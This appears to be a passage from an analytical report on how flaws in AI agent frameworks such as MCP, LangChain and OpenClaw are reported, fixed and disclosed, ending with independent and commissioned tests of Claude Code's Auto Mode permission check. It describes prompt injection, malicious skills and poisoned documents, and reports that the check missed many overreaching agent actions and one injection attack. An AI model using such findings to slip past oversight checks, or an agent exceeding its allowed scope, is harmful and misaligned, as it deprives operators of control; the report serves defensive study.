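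Anthropic may no longer be able to settle the matter alone. Tom's Hardware notes that the company gave MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, before OX Security published its report, and that OpenAI and Google have adopted the standard.

### Four questions for deciding a dispute

The disagreements above depend on a few facts that an outsider can usually check: whether the behaviour is on by default, whether the developers document it where users will look, whether someone other than the operator can trigger it, and whether anyone downstream can fix it, such as an operator or the developer of a product built on the framework. The table gives these facts for Google's assistant and for MCP.

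| Question | Google's developer assistant | Starting local MCP servers |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes, without a login, and the deployment command published it | Yes, the official libraries run the command they are given |
| Documented where users look? | Apparently not, since it was missing from the list of applications | Anthropic expects developers to check the input, but their customers have little reason to read about MCP |
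| Can someone other than the operator trigger it? | Yes, anyone who could reach the server | Not if the operator writes the configuration, but yes if strangers' input can reach it |
| Can anyone downstream fix it? | Operators could block access if they knew about it, but only Google could change the default | Yes, each product's developers can, and some have |

The third question matters most. If only the operator can trigger the behaviour, nobody gains new power, and the developers can reasonably call it intended. If a stranger can trigger it, good documentation may reduce the number of victims and shift some of the blame, but the stranger still gains access. The first two questions help show how many people are exposed, and the fourth shows who has to act.

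By these tests, the flaw in Google's kit was a vulnerability, and Google's first refusal was wrong if the press accounts are accurate. A stranger could use the assistant, and developers who deployed their agents in the usual way had no good reason to suspect it was there.

For MCP, the answer differs between the products built on it and the libraries themselves. A product that lets strangers supply the command has a vulnerability, and its developers should fix it whatever Anthropic does. The libraries behave as intended when the operator supplies the command, so Anthropic had grounds to reject the claim that every application built on MCP is vulnerable. Its decision to change nothing is harder to justify, because a warning or an extra setting in the libraries would mean little extra work for careful developers and might have prevented several of the flaws that OX Security found.

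## How is a finding reported, fixed and published?

An auditor who finds a flaw normally tells the developers first and the public later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. The delay gives the developers time to write a fix before attackers can read about the flaw. Researchers usually set a deadline for publication, because developers have less reason to hurry if they know the flaw will stay secret.

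### From private report to public record

A typical disclosure has eight steps, though the order of the middle ones varies:

1. The researcher writes to the developers privately, listing the affected versions and usually attaching a proof of concept. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, gives security email addresses and GitHub's private reports as the preferred routes.
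2. The developers acknowledge the report. If they don't answer, the researcher can ask a coordinator to reach them, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC).
3. The developers reproduce the flaw on their own copy and decide whether they accept it as one.
4. They rate its severity, usually with a CVSS score.
5. They write and test a fix, sometimes starting from one that the researcher suggested.
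6. An organisation with authority to issue CVE numbers reserves one. GitHub does this for many open-source projects. CERT/CC does it when no affected company can or will.
7. The developers draft an advisory. When CERT/CC coordinates the case, it typically shares its own draft with them and the reporter one to two weeks before publication, according to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*.
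8. The developers release the fix and the advisory, ideally together. The researcher's technical account appears then or some weeks later.

The CVE record then passes into the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and similar collections, which many companies' security tools search.

### Deadlines

There is no standard deadline for publishing a finding. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets 45 days from the first report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, long allowed 90 days, and VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows 120.

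| Organisation | Normal deadline | Announced change |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for others |
| VulnCheck | 120 days | |
| OpenAI | None fixed | |

CERT/CC considers its 45-day disclosure deadline already hard for a large organisation to meet and doubts that a shorter one would help. It also argues that if no responsible body published flaws, frustrated researchers would publish them on their own to force developers to act. It will publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a standard.

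OpenAI normally publishes only with the developers' consent. It makes exceptions, for instance when there is credible evidence of attacks or the developers haven't acted diligently. This policy suits a volunteer who needs four months to fix something, but OpenAI decides what counts as diligent, and users can't know when they will hear about a flaw.

A company may want different rules for the reports it receives than for those it sends. In its terms for outside researchers on the bug bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until it has confirmed in writing that they may. It says it supports their right to publish, but that clause sets no deadline for its answer, whereas Anthropic does give a deadline to the maintainers who receive its own reports.

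### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines in November 2026, three days apart, and gave AI as the reason. Keeping a flaw secret for a long time made sense only if nobody else would find it in the meantime and attackers would need time to work out an attack from the fix.

In *Policy and Disclosure*, Natalie Silvanovich (2026) of Project Zero argues that language models have made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw, and that attackers can now turn a published fix into an attack almost at once. The team also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one. Under its new policy, the team has dropped most exceptions and publishes its findings on a fixed day.

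The change also removes the extra time that users had to install a fix. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a flaw fixed on day 83 became public on day 113. Now it becomes public on day 90, a week after the fix. A flaw fixed on day 47 stays secret longer under the current rule, for 90 days instead of 77. From 2028, however, Project Zero would publish that flaw on day 30, which is 17 days before the fix.

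Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives similar reasons and reports that the company is seeing more rediscovery, but gives no rate. Anthropic still plans to wait 30 days after a fix before publishing full technical details, down from 45. Silvanovich considers such a wait pointless and even harmful, because it makes users think the flaw is still secret.

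For open-source agent frameworks, Silvanovich is mostly right, since anyone can read the code change that fixes a flaw. But a researcher's account can contain more than the fix reveals. Attackers could learn of an unsafe loader from LangGraph's msgpack fix, but Porat's account also showed how to reach it through a database query. Holding back an account like that still gives operators some time to update.

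The two organisations also treat severity differently. Project Zero ignores it when setting a disclosure date, because severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw. Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as moderate instead of high gains 15 days. Maintainers who are making progress can also ask for 14 more days.

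Software companies told Project Zero that a sudden change to its deadline could leave users exposed to unfixed flaws. They also warned that developers might fix flaws that had deadlines before more serious ones that didn't, or stop trying to meet a deadline they considered impossible. Project Zero responded by shortening its deadline in stages.

Announced deadlines also aren't always kept. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that Anthropic was still holding back serious flaws that had passed its old 90-day limit. It gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days. The new deadlines don't cover findings that no person has reviewed, and Anthropic didn't specify a deadline for those.

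Another response is to announce a flaw before describing it. According to Willis (2025), Project Zero began a trial in July 2025 in which it names the affected product and the date the deadline expires within about a week of reporting a flaw. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets readers check later that the company didn't alter its account.

### Three LangChain flaws reported on the same day

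On 3 December 2025, Vladimir Tokarev of the data security company Cyera reported three flaws to LangChain. The dates below come from *LangDrained* (Tokarev, 2026).

| Flaw | What an attacker could read | Advisory and fix | Days after report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQLite injection in LangGraph, CVE-2025-67644 | Saved conversations | 9 December 2025 | 6 |
| Unescaped marker in LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Passwords and keys in the server's settings | 23 December 2025 | 20 |
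| Path traversal in LangChain, CVE-2026-34070 | Certain types of file on the server | 26 March 2026 | 113 |

The first is the injection that Porat later used in his chain, and the second is the flaw he published as LangGrinch. The third was in an old feature that loads prompts from files. A prompt's settings could specify which file to read, and LangChain didn't check that the file was in an expected folder.

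Tokarev doesn't explain why the third took so much longer. If he had followed CERT/CC's deadline, he would have published it on 17 January, more than two months before the fix. Project Zero's 90 days would have ended on 3 March. Instead, he waited for the fix and, by his account, published the same day.

The official records came later. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026) shows that GitHub reserved the CVE number on 25 March but the record became public only on 31 March. GCVE (2026) dates GitHub's review of the advisory to 27 March and the NVD entry to 31 March. Red Hat, a software company that includes LangChain in some of its products, also logged the flaw on 31 March, according to MITRE's CVE record, and issued its own updates for two products. A security team that relied on CVE records would therefore have learned of the flaw five days after Cyera described how to exploit it.

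The second flaw shows that it can be hard to tell who found what. Cyata (2025), the company that published Porat's account, dates his report to 4 December, one day after Tokarev's, and LangChain's acknowledgement to 5 December. It dates the advisory to 24 December, a day later than Cyera does, perhaps because of time zones. LangChain's advisory, in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), credits Porat with the main bug, and credits Tokarev and another researcher with findings that led to stricter default settings, so Cyera's statement that it discovered all three flaws is too simple.

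Cyata withheld a ready-made exploit to give security teams time, but OSV's copy of LangChain's advisory includes a short demonstration. If the original advisory also included it, withholding the exploit achieved little.

In May 2026, LangChain published another advisory, OSV's *GHSA-pjwx-r37v-7724* (2026), about older functions that still rebuilt too many kinds of object from data an attacker might control. LangChain also fixed a way to bypass the December fix, and decided to retire three of the older functions rather than keep supporting them for this use.

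These cases support the argument about rediscovery. Corgea lists four people who reported the path traversal, and the May advisory credits seven accounts for two related problems. LangChain is a popular target, though, so duplicates are probably more common there than in most software.

### What attackers do after publication

Attackers may exploit a flaw within hours of its disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) reported that they were exploiting a critical flaw in Langflow, a visual tool for building agents, within 20 hours. Installing updates every week would have been too slow to prevent this.

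Attackers also exploit flaws that have already been patched. Flowise, another visual tool for building agents, released version 3.0.6 in September 2025 to fix CVE-2025-59528, a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in the component that connects agents to MCP servers. VulnCheck reported attacks using it in April 2026, months after the patch, though attacks may have started earlier. A shorter disclosure deadline wouldn't have helped these victims, who hadn't installed the available fix.

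### Where agents don't fit the procedure

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can release a fixed version and that users can install it. Some findings about agents don't meet either condition.

A weakness in a language model may have no patch, as in Lusk's experiment with a poisoned document. The developers can replace the model or limit what the agent may do, but they can't promise that the attack will fail from a certain version onward. When there is no fix, a disclosure deadline only sets when other people learn of the problem. Such findings usually appear as research papers without an advisory, so tools that check a company's software against lists of known flaws won't flag them.

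A flaw in a shared protocol is hard to disclose privately because so many developers are responsible for fixing it. OX Security could list ten products affected by the way MCP starts local servers, but nobody has a complete list of applications with the same mistake. If a researcher tells hundreds of developers privately, the flaw will probably leak, and if the researcher tells only a few, the others learn about it from the news. Anthropic's policy for flaws that its models discover has a clause for patterns that affect many projects. Under that clause, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the information they need before publication, but the clause doesn't explain how to find them all.

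OpenAI dealt with a simpler version of this problem in 2026, when researchers found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. According to OpenAI, PHP's maintainers led the repairs, while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the flaws became public. The work took two months. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that OpenAI then drew up a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. The plan depends on maintainers who can repair the shared code. For MCP, that would mean changing the official libraries, which OX Security says Anthropic declined to do.

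Keeping a malicious skill secret mainly helps the attacker, who already knows what it does. The marketplace should remove the skill at once and tell everyone who installed it to delete it and anything it made them install, then change their passwords. Updating OpenClaw wouldn't have solved the problem for someone who had followed the instructions in yahoofinance.

A company can repair a hosted service without telling anyone, because customers have nothing to install. But customers still need to know if attackers could have used the flaw before the repair, so that they can check their records for signs of an attack and replace any exposed keys. Companies can disclose such flaws, as Amazon did when it published a CVE for its AgentCore flaw. Confirming a repair to a hosted service can also be hard. Silvanovich describes repeated discussions with companies over whether they had fixed code that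 users never receive, and Project Zero will no longer let the answer affect when it publishes.

### Accepted flaws without a CVE

Some flaws that developers accept and fix never get a CVE, so a company that tracks only CVEs can miss them. Costa's *It's Not Just XSS Anymore*, a study by the security company Safety, measured this for PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. The study covered advisories that GitHub reviewed and published between January and June 2026.

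| Python advisories, January to June 2026 | Total | Without a CVE | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software | 347 | 69 | 20% |
| Everything else | 1,005 | 98 | 10% |
| All | 1,352 | 167 | 12% |

The often-repeated figure of 12 per cent is therefore correct for that half-year. Costa's claim that these advisories "never get a CVE" is too strong, because some of the June advisories may have received one later. The comparison between AI and other software is also uncertain, because one agent framework, PraisonAI, accounted for 120 of the 347 AI advisories, 38 of them published on a single day. Costa left PraisonAI out when checking whether AI advisories were really increasing, but doesn't report doing the same for missing CVEs. If many of the 69 AI advisories without CVEs belong to PraisonAI, the 20 per cent reflects how one project handled its reports. Safety also sells a database that includes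 flaws without CVEs.

The figure doesn't include flaws that developers fixed without publishing an advisory, so it understates how much a CVE list leaves out. Anthropic's public dashboard suggests that developers do this regularly. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in open-source projects and knew of 629 that the maintainers had fixed. In total, all its findings had received 230 CVEs and 503 GitHub advisories, and one finding can have both. Anthropic notes that some maintainers released a fix without an advisory, a choice it leaves to them.

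Developers sometimes have good reason not to request a CVE number, for example if the flaw existed only in a test version that few people installed. Check Point reported a flaw in Microsoft Agent Framework before the general release, which may be why the flaw had no CVE number. But without a number, operators have a harder time finding out whether they need an update. They can reduce the risk of missing one by following the project's own advisories and release notes as well as CVE lists.

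### Safe harbours

Researchers can face legal trouble for testing systems they don't own, even if they mean well. A safe harbour is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Those rules typically limit which systems researchers may test and what they may do with the data they find.

The promise binds only the organisation that makes it, so a prosecutor or another company can still act, and the law in the researcher's country still applies. In the United States, the Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but that policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits.

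This matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because one agent involves many companies. Suppose a researcher tests a shop's customer service agent, which runs on OpenClaw, uses a model from Anthropic, is hosted by Amazon and answers on Telegram. A promise from the shop doesn't bind the other companies. The model provider could still close the researcher's account for sending prompts that look like attacks. Someone who tests OpenClaw on their own computer avoids most of these problems, but not the one with the model provider.

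In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published standard terms for this kind of work called the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith testing of its AI systems as authorised and not to take legal action over it. It also agrees to make limited exceptions to terms of service that would forbid the tests, and to support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. The terms apply only to systems that the company owns or controls, so in the example above the researcher would still need permission from the owners of the other systems.

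A company's conditions can also make its disclosure policy less reassuring. In its responsible disclosure policy, Anthropic promises to take good-faith reports seriously but requires researchers to comply with all applicable laws, which doesn't help a researcher who is unsure whether a test is legal. The policy also excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions, although they may find real flaws.

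Longpre and colleagues proposed a broader system in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for researchers. They ask AI companies to accept reports about harmful behaviour as well as security holes, and to offer legal protection for such research. A coordinating centre would pass each report to every company whose systems might share the flaw. This would help with the two hardest cases above, model weaknesses that have no patch and flaws with many owners. It wouldn't fix the model weaknesses, but researchers would have somewhere to report them.

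Disclose.io (2026), in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, reviewed ten US state bills on advanced AI and found that none offers a safe harbour to researchers who use AI in their work. The bills regulate developers rather than researchers. One, from Michigan, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model", which could lead them to block requests that honest auditors also need to make.

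### Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

Most of this procedure is voluntary, but the EU has made part of it compulsory. The Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) covers hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU. Its reporting duties (Article 14) apply from 11 September 2026, and most of its other requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It sends these reports through a shared platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also inform affected users, but it doesn't have to publish the reports.

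The duty begins when attackers exploit a flaw, so a researcher's demonstration alone doesn't trigger it. If the attacks on Langflow had affected a product built with it after the start date, the product's manufacturer would have had to report them. The manufacturer wouldn't have to report an unexploited flaw that Check Point had shown it privately.

The law does not cover free software that nobody supplies commercially. Organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use have lighter duties, which include reporting exploited flaws if they take part in the development. The OpenClaw Foundation might count as such an organisation. A company that sells a product based on OpenClaw would have the full duties of a manufacturer, even though it may depend on the project's volunteers for a fix.

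From December 2027, manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy. They will have to publish information about flaws once a fix is available and report any flaw they find in an open-source component to its maintainers. These rules should reduce the number of silent fixes in products sold in the EU. They will help less with hosted agents, because the law covers an online service only if it is part of a product that needs it to perform one of its functions.

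## How do incentives and the volume of reports affect what audits are worth?

OpenClaw received 1,309 security advisories between 10 January and 30 April 2026, about twelve a day. The rates are calculated from OpenClaw's totals. The 28 reports missing from the last two columns were presumably still open.

| Reports to 30 April 2026 | Received | Published | Closed as invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated critical | 109 | 14 (13%) | 95 (87%) |
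| All others | 1,200 | 521 (43%) | 651 (54%) |
| Total | 1,309 | 535 (41%) | 746 (57%) |

Steinberger concludes that reports claiming the highest severity are the least likely to be valid. The figures are consistent with this, but they may exaggerate the difference in validity between severity levels. Maintainers can lower the severity of a report they accept, so a flaw filed as critical may be published as high. They have no reason to change the rating of a report they reject.

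OpenClaw's maintainers also judge reports about their own software, under scope rules they wrote. A closed report may describe real behavior that the maintainers consider intended. Outsiders can't check these decisions because GitHub keeps closed reports private. If the maintainers were wrong about one in twenty of the 746 reports they closed, they rejected about 37 real flaws.

### Why so many reports arrive

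Researchers build careers on published flaws, and Steinberger calls every CVE against OpenClaw "a career trophy". Fort ranked contributors by the number and severity of their advisories, and AISLE came first. Such a ranking gives researchers a reason to split one underlying mistake into several reports and to argue for high severity scores. It also rewards real work, since OpenClaw accepted all 15 advisories that put AISLE first.

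Many auditors, including Check Point, OX Security, Safety and Unit 42's parent company, sell a remedy for the problems they report. This incentive hasn't made their findings false, and developers have patched many of the flaws, but it probably affects which problems the companies study and which numbers they put in headlines. They also gain little from announcing that they found nothing, so published audits probably overstate how often audits find flaws. Lusk, who had nothing to sell, did report two frameworks in which he found no flaws.

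AI has made reports much easier to write, but not as easy to check. The best public record of this effect comes from curl, a program for transferring data. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, thinks it has about thirty billion installations. Curl isn't an agent, but its maintainers publish much more about the reports they receive than OpenClaw's do.

### curl's bug bounty

In 2026 curl was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024, according to *The pressure*, on daniel.haxx.se. The project had already tried to reduce the number of reports by ending the rewards it had paid for valid ones since April 2019, which had come to over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that proved to be vulnerabilities fell sharply in 2025. Stenberg blamed invented reports written by AI, worse reports from people, and reporters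 who argued at length about severity but didn't help with fixes.

Curl stopped paying bug bounties at the end of January 2026. According to its new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, a bounty gives people too strong a reason to make up problems. But money can't be the whole explanation. Ruby, Node and Rails also paid rewards, and figures from HackerOne, which ran curl's programme, showed that their numbers of reports were flat or falling slightly.

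curl then took reports through GitHub for a month and disliked it, partly because GitHub offers no way to publish rejected reports. On 1 March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* summarises what followed: the volume doubled again, but the share of confirmed reports recovered.

| Reports to curl | Arrangement | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
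| Before 2025 | Cash rewards | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Cash rewards | Under 5% |
| Spring 2026 | No rewards | About 15–16% |

Stenberg attributes the recovery to changes in tooling rather than to the end of the bounty. Asked what curl had done differently, he replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In his informal poll, maintainers of dozens of other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend, which supports his explanation. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) calls this period the "high quality chaos era".

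Accurate reports proved harder to handle than false ones, because each needs a repair, an advisory and a search for when the flaw entered the code. By the autumn, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). To recover, the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports during July. Since 26 October they have asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that more people can help. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers more time to use those flaws before a release fixes them.

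OpenClaw accepted 41 per cent of its reports, a far higher share than curl did even in its good years. The rates aren't strictly comparable, since OpenClaw's code is new and curl's is almost thirty years old. Valid reports alone would have strained a small team, because OpenClaw's maintainers published nearly five a day.

### What the filters cost

Both projects ask for a way to reproduce the flaw in each report. Steinberger would rather read a "slightly broken report with a real reproduction" than a well-formatted report without one. Asking for a reproduction still stops people from reporting flaws that don't exist, but it no longer limits the volume much, because AI tools now write good reproductions. It may also exclude real flaws that are hard to trigger on request, such as those that depend on timing or on an outside chat platform.

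Maintainers can quickly check whether a report is in scope, but they may then reject a flaw that is part of an attack chain. LangGraph's msgpack flaw looked minor until Porat found another flaw that supplied its input. Stenberg now wants to reject more reports about strange combinations of curl's options that no real application would use. That is sensible for curl, where a programmer chooses the options, but it would be riskier for an agent framework because a stranger's text can lead a model to combine tools in ways no programmer would.

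OpenClaw sorts public issues and proposed code changes with a program called ClawSweeper, and scans changes for flaws before accepting them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, tested how well two common scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, detect the kinds of flaw in OpenClaw's advisories. With standard rules, the scanners caught 22 and 14 per cent of the flaws in the test set. With rules written for agents, they caught 67 and 75 per cent, but in a trial on current code they produced so many warnings that people had to do a lot of sorting.

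Language models also have trouble telling bugs from vulnerabilities. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (daniel.haxx.se) that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and treated 36 as ordinary bugs and three as no bug at all. The patch suggested in the remaining report would have created the weakness it warned about. So 91 per cent of the reports identified something worth fixing, though only 11 per cent identified vulnerabilities. Some of the 746 reports that OpenClaw closed may also have identified bugs worth fixing.

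Steinberger also argues that researchers should get more credit for finding and fixing a flaw than for filing a report with a frightening title. Researchers would then do some of the work that their reports create. But this favours researchers who know the codebase, and someone good at breaking into systems may not be good at repairing them. A hurried patch may also block only the attack described in the report.

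Paying maintainers helps a project handle more reports without rejecting any. Tencent has supplied OpenClaw with full-time maintainers, NVIDIA has given engineering time, and a second employee of the foundation now shares the work of releases with Steinberger. In return, Tencent may learn of some flaws before other users do, because its security team has a direct channel to the project for exchanging information about vulnerabilities. curl has had less help. Stenberg promised to keep supporting paying customers during the July pause, but no new companies signed up.

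### Do audits make agents safer?

OpenClaw has issued hundreds of fixes, and each one makes operators who install it safer from the flaw it addresses. It is harder to show that the software is becoming safer overall.

Developers can fix serious flaws quickly. OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked within a day. curl took 29 days to fix a severe flaw reported on 15 September, even after cutting two weeks from its release schedule. These are prominent cases, and a typical fix may be slower. Zhang and colleagues collected 602 OpenClaw advisories up to 15 May but couldn't recover the code changes that fixed 130 of them, so those fixes are hard for outsiders to date or check.

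Some repairs don't work. Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *x.js*, rebuilt attacks on packages from npm, the JavaScript collection through which people can also install OpenClaw. For 94 advisories, the attack still succeeded against the version listed as patched, and in two packages it worked even against the latest release. They tried only the original attacks, so they couldn't detect patches that leave a variant open. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 1,646 cases in which open-source developers needed more than one patch for a vulnerability, and found it hard to tell after which patch the flaw was gone.

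The same kinds of flaws also recur in OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw Security Guide*, Dragos reviews the releases from February to October 2026 and finds that every wave of fixes addressed ways around command approval and lists of approved senders. Some of those fixed in February involved programs that launch other programs. The August release fixed more of these, along with approvals that still applied after a command's inputs had changed. This supports Suwansathit and colleagues' argument that extending a list of forbidden commands won't solve the problem.

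The scanner study supports the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues wrote their rules from 229 earlier advisories and tested them on 217 later ones, where they worked almost as well. Most of the newly reported flaws therefore resembled old ones closely enough for the same rules to catch them, although broad rules will match a lot of code. Auditors had shown the developers what kinds of mistake to look for, and they kept finding the same kinds. The advisories don't show whether the developers were still making these mistakes or had made them all months earlier.

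#### Users on old versions

There is no good recent count of operators running vulnerable versions. *ASTELD* (2026), an academic review of OpenClaw, repeats reports of about 500,000 instances facing the internet, with more than 15,000 open to known attacks that run code. The first figure is about eight times Censys's count from the end of March, and the second closely matches SecurityScorecard's count from February. *ASTELD*'s two figures probably come from different methods and dates, so dividing one by the other wouldn't give the share of operators who haven't updated.

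Some people can't install a fix themselves. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* and other posts, Stenberg (2026) describes a US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's library on a Windows machine and asked him to update it. He couldn't, because another company had built that copy into its own application. People who use products derived from OpenClaw likewise depend on the makers of those products for fixes.

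The volume of advisories can also keep warnings from reaching defenders. OpenClaw once published more than 200 in about three weeks, many without a CVE number. According to VPNCentral's *OpenClaw advisory wave exposes a growing split between GitHub and CVE tracking*, the company VulnCheck offered to assign CVE numbers to 170 of them. MITRE, which helps run the CVE system, objected that the procedure wasn't meant for claiming a whole supplier. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore, quoted by Socket, thought MITRE was being pedantic when someone was willing to do the work.

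#### Exploitation

Publishing a flaw can hurt people who don't update, as the attacks on Langflow and Flowise showed. There is less evidence about OpenClaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, and it lists none of OpenClaw's CVEs. That is mildly reassuring, but many operators run OpenClaw on a personal machine, and few of them would investigate or report a break-in.

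#### Fewer reports or fewer flaws?

Steinberger writes that reports to OpenClaw fell significantly by the end of April, and he credits the hardening of the software. That may be part of the reason, but researchers may also have stopped pursuing findings that the scope rules exclude, or moved on to newer targets. Reports can fall without the software becoming any safer. curl received almost none in July 2026 because its maintainers had stopped accepting them.

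Counts of published advisories are no better as a measure. In November, Dragos found 300 on OpenClaw's list, 153 of them high severity, but OpenClaw had already published 535 by April. Dragos seems to have counted only the recent part of the list, because 75 of the 300 are dated 30 June and the other 225 are dated 11 September. If so, OpenClaw has published at least 300 more since the end of June. The dates are also when OpenClaw published the advisories, which may have been long after researchers found the flaws.

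The same caution applies to larger collections. GitHub reviewed 4,101 advisories in 2025, its lowest number since 2021. GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends* attributes the drop to staff reviewing far fewer old vulnerabilities, not to a fall in new reports.

To show that OpenClaw has fewer flaws, auditors would have to search different versions with equal effort and find fewer in the later ones. None of these counts controls for effort. They support the narrower conclusion that audits have removed many individual flaws for people who update, while some of the designs behind those flaws remain.

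### What one audit can establish

An audit covers one version in one configuration, searched for a limited time. Dragos counted 153 flaws fixed in OpenClaw's August release alone, so a report on the July version was soon out of date. It listed flaws that had since been fixed and did not cover any that the new code introduced.

An audit that finds nothing serious is weak evidence that nothing serious is there. When Anthropic's Mythos model first scanned curl, it found one low-severity problem. In June 2026, an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week on the code and listed 22 issues, one of which curl was treating as a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, weekly email of 12 June). Three months later, a researcher at Anthropic reported CVE-2026-92392, a flaw that could in rare conditions let a malicious server run code on the user's machine. It was one of only three high-severity flaws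 in curl since 2021. The earlier searches may have missed it, or it may have entered the code afterwards.

The choice of test matters as much as its date, as results for Auto Mode, a control in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, show. Auto Mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with an automatic check that lets safe actions through and is meant to block dangerous ones. Anthropic made it the default on several plans in August 2026 and published results from tests it had run or arranged. Two sets of independent results are also public.

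| Who ran the test | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic | 72 prompt injection scenarios, ten attempts each | 0 of 720 attacks succeeded |
| Apollo Research, working with Anthropic | Artificial attacks inserted into coding sessions | Missed 12% at first, 7% after changes |
| Anthropic, through a research company | Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | Auto Mode missed 11%, the testers 86% |
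| Ji and colleagues, independent | 253 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | Missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped |
| Johann Rehberger, independent | Three versions of an attack, five runs each | 3, 3 and 4 runs succeeded |

The commissioned result of zero is the most striking, but it provides the least evidence about Auto Mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against its latest models without the check. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, that is two attacks out of 2,160. The models resisted nearly every attack on their own, so Auto Mode had almost nothing to stop. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests, and with no successes in 72 scenarios, the true success rate for similar scenarios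 could still be about 4 per cent.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether Auto Mode stops an agent from going too far when nobody is attacking it. In each task, the user's aim was clear, but the instructions left open how much the agent might change. Auto Mode let 93 of the 253 actions through unexamined because they were edits to files inside the project. Among the 160 it did examine, it missed 70 per cent of those it should have stopped and blocked 32 per cent of those it should have allowed. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17 per cent in real use. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to their harder tasks and don't regard the two figures as contradictory.

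Rehberger's attack, published on 26 August, used prompt injection to run code, so it is closer to what Trajectory Labs tested. It succeeded against Claude Opus 5, one of the models that had stopped every commissioned attack. As *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* points out, his attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be true. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but one success shows that the zero success rate in the commissioned tests doesn't hold for every attack.

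The tests arranged by Anthropic produced the favourable results, but the tests also differ in their tasks, models and dates, so they can't show whether the source of funding made a difference. Anthropic did publish Apollo Research's unflattering figures, and it had no access to the attacks used for the retest. But a company that commissions a test chooses the question and can choose what to release. The same announcement reports that 5.83 per cent of the Trajectory Labs attacks succeeded against a competitor, OpenAI's Codex, in its comparable mode, and mentions in a footnote that OpenAI had since released a new version. Independent researchers have a reason to prefer dramatic failures, which attract more attention than controls that worked.

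Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved prompt injection, but wanted more independent confirmation. Despite its headline result, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
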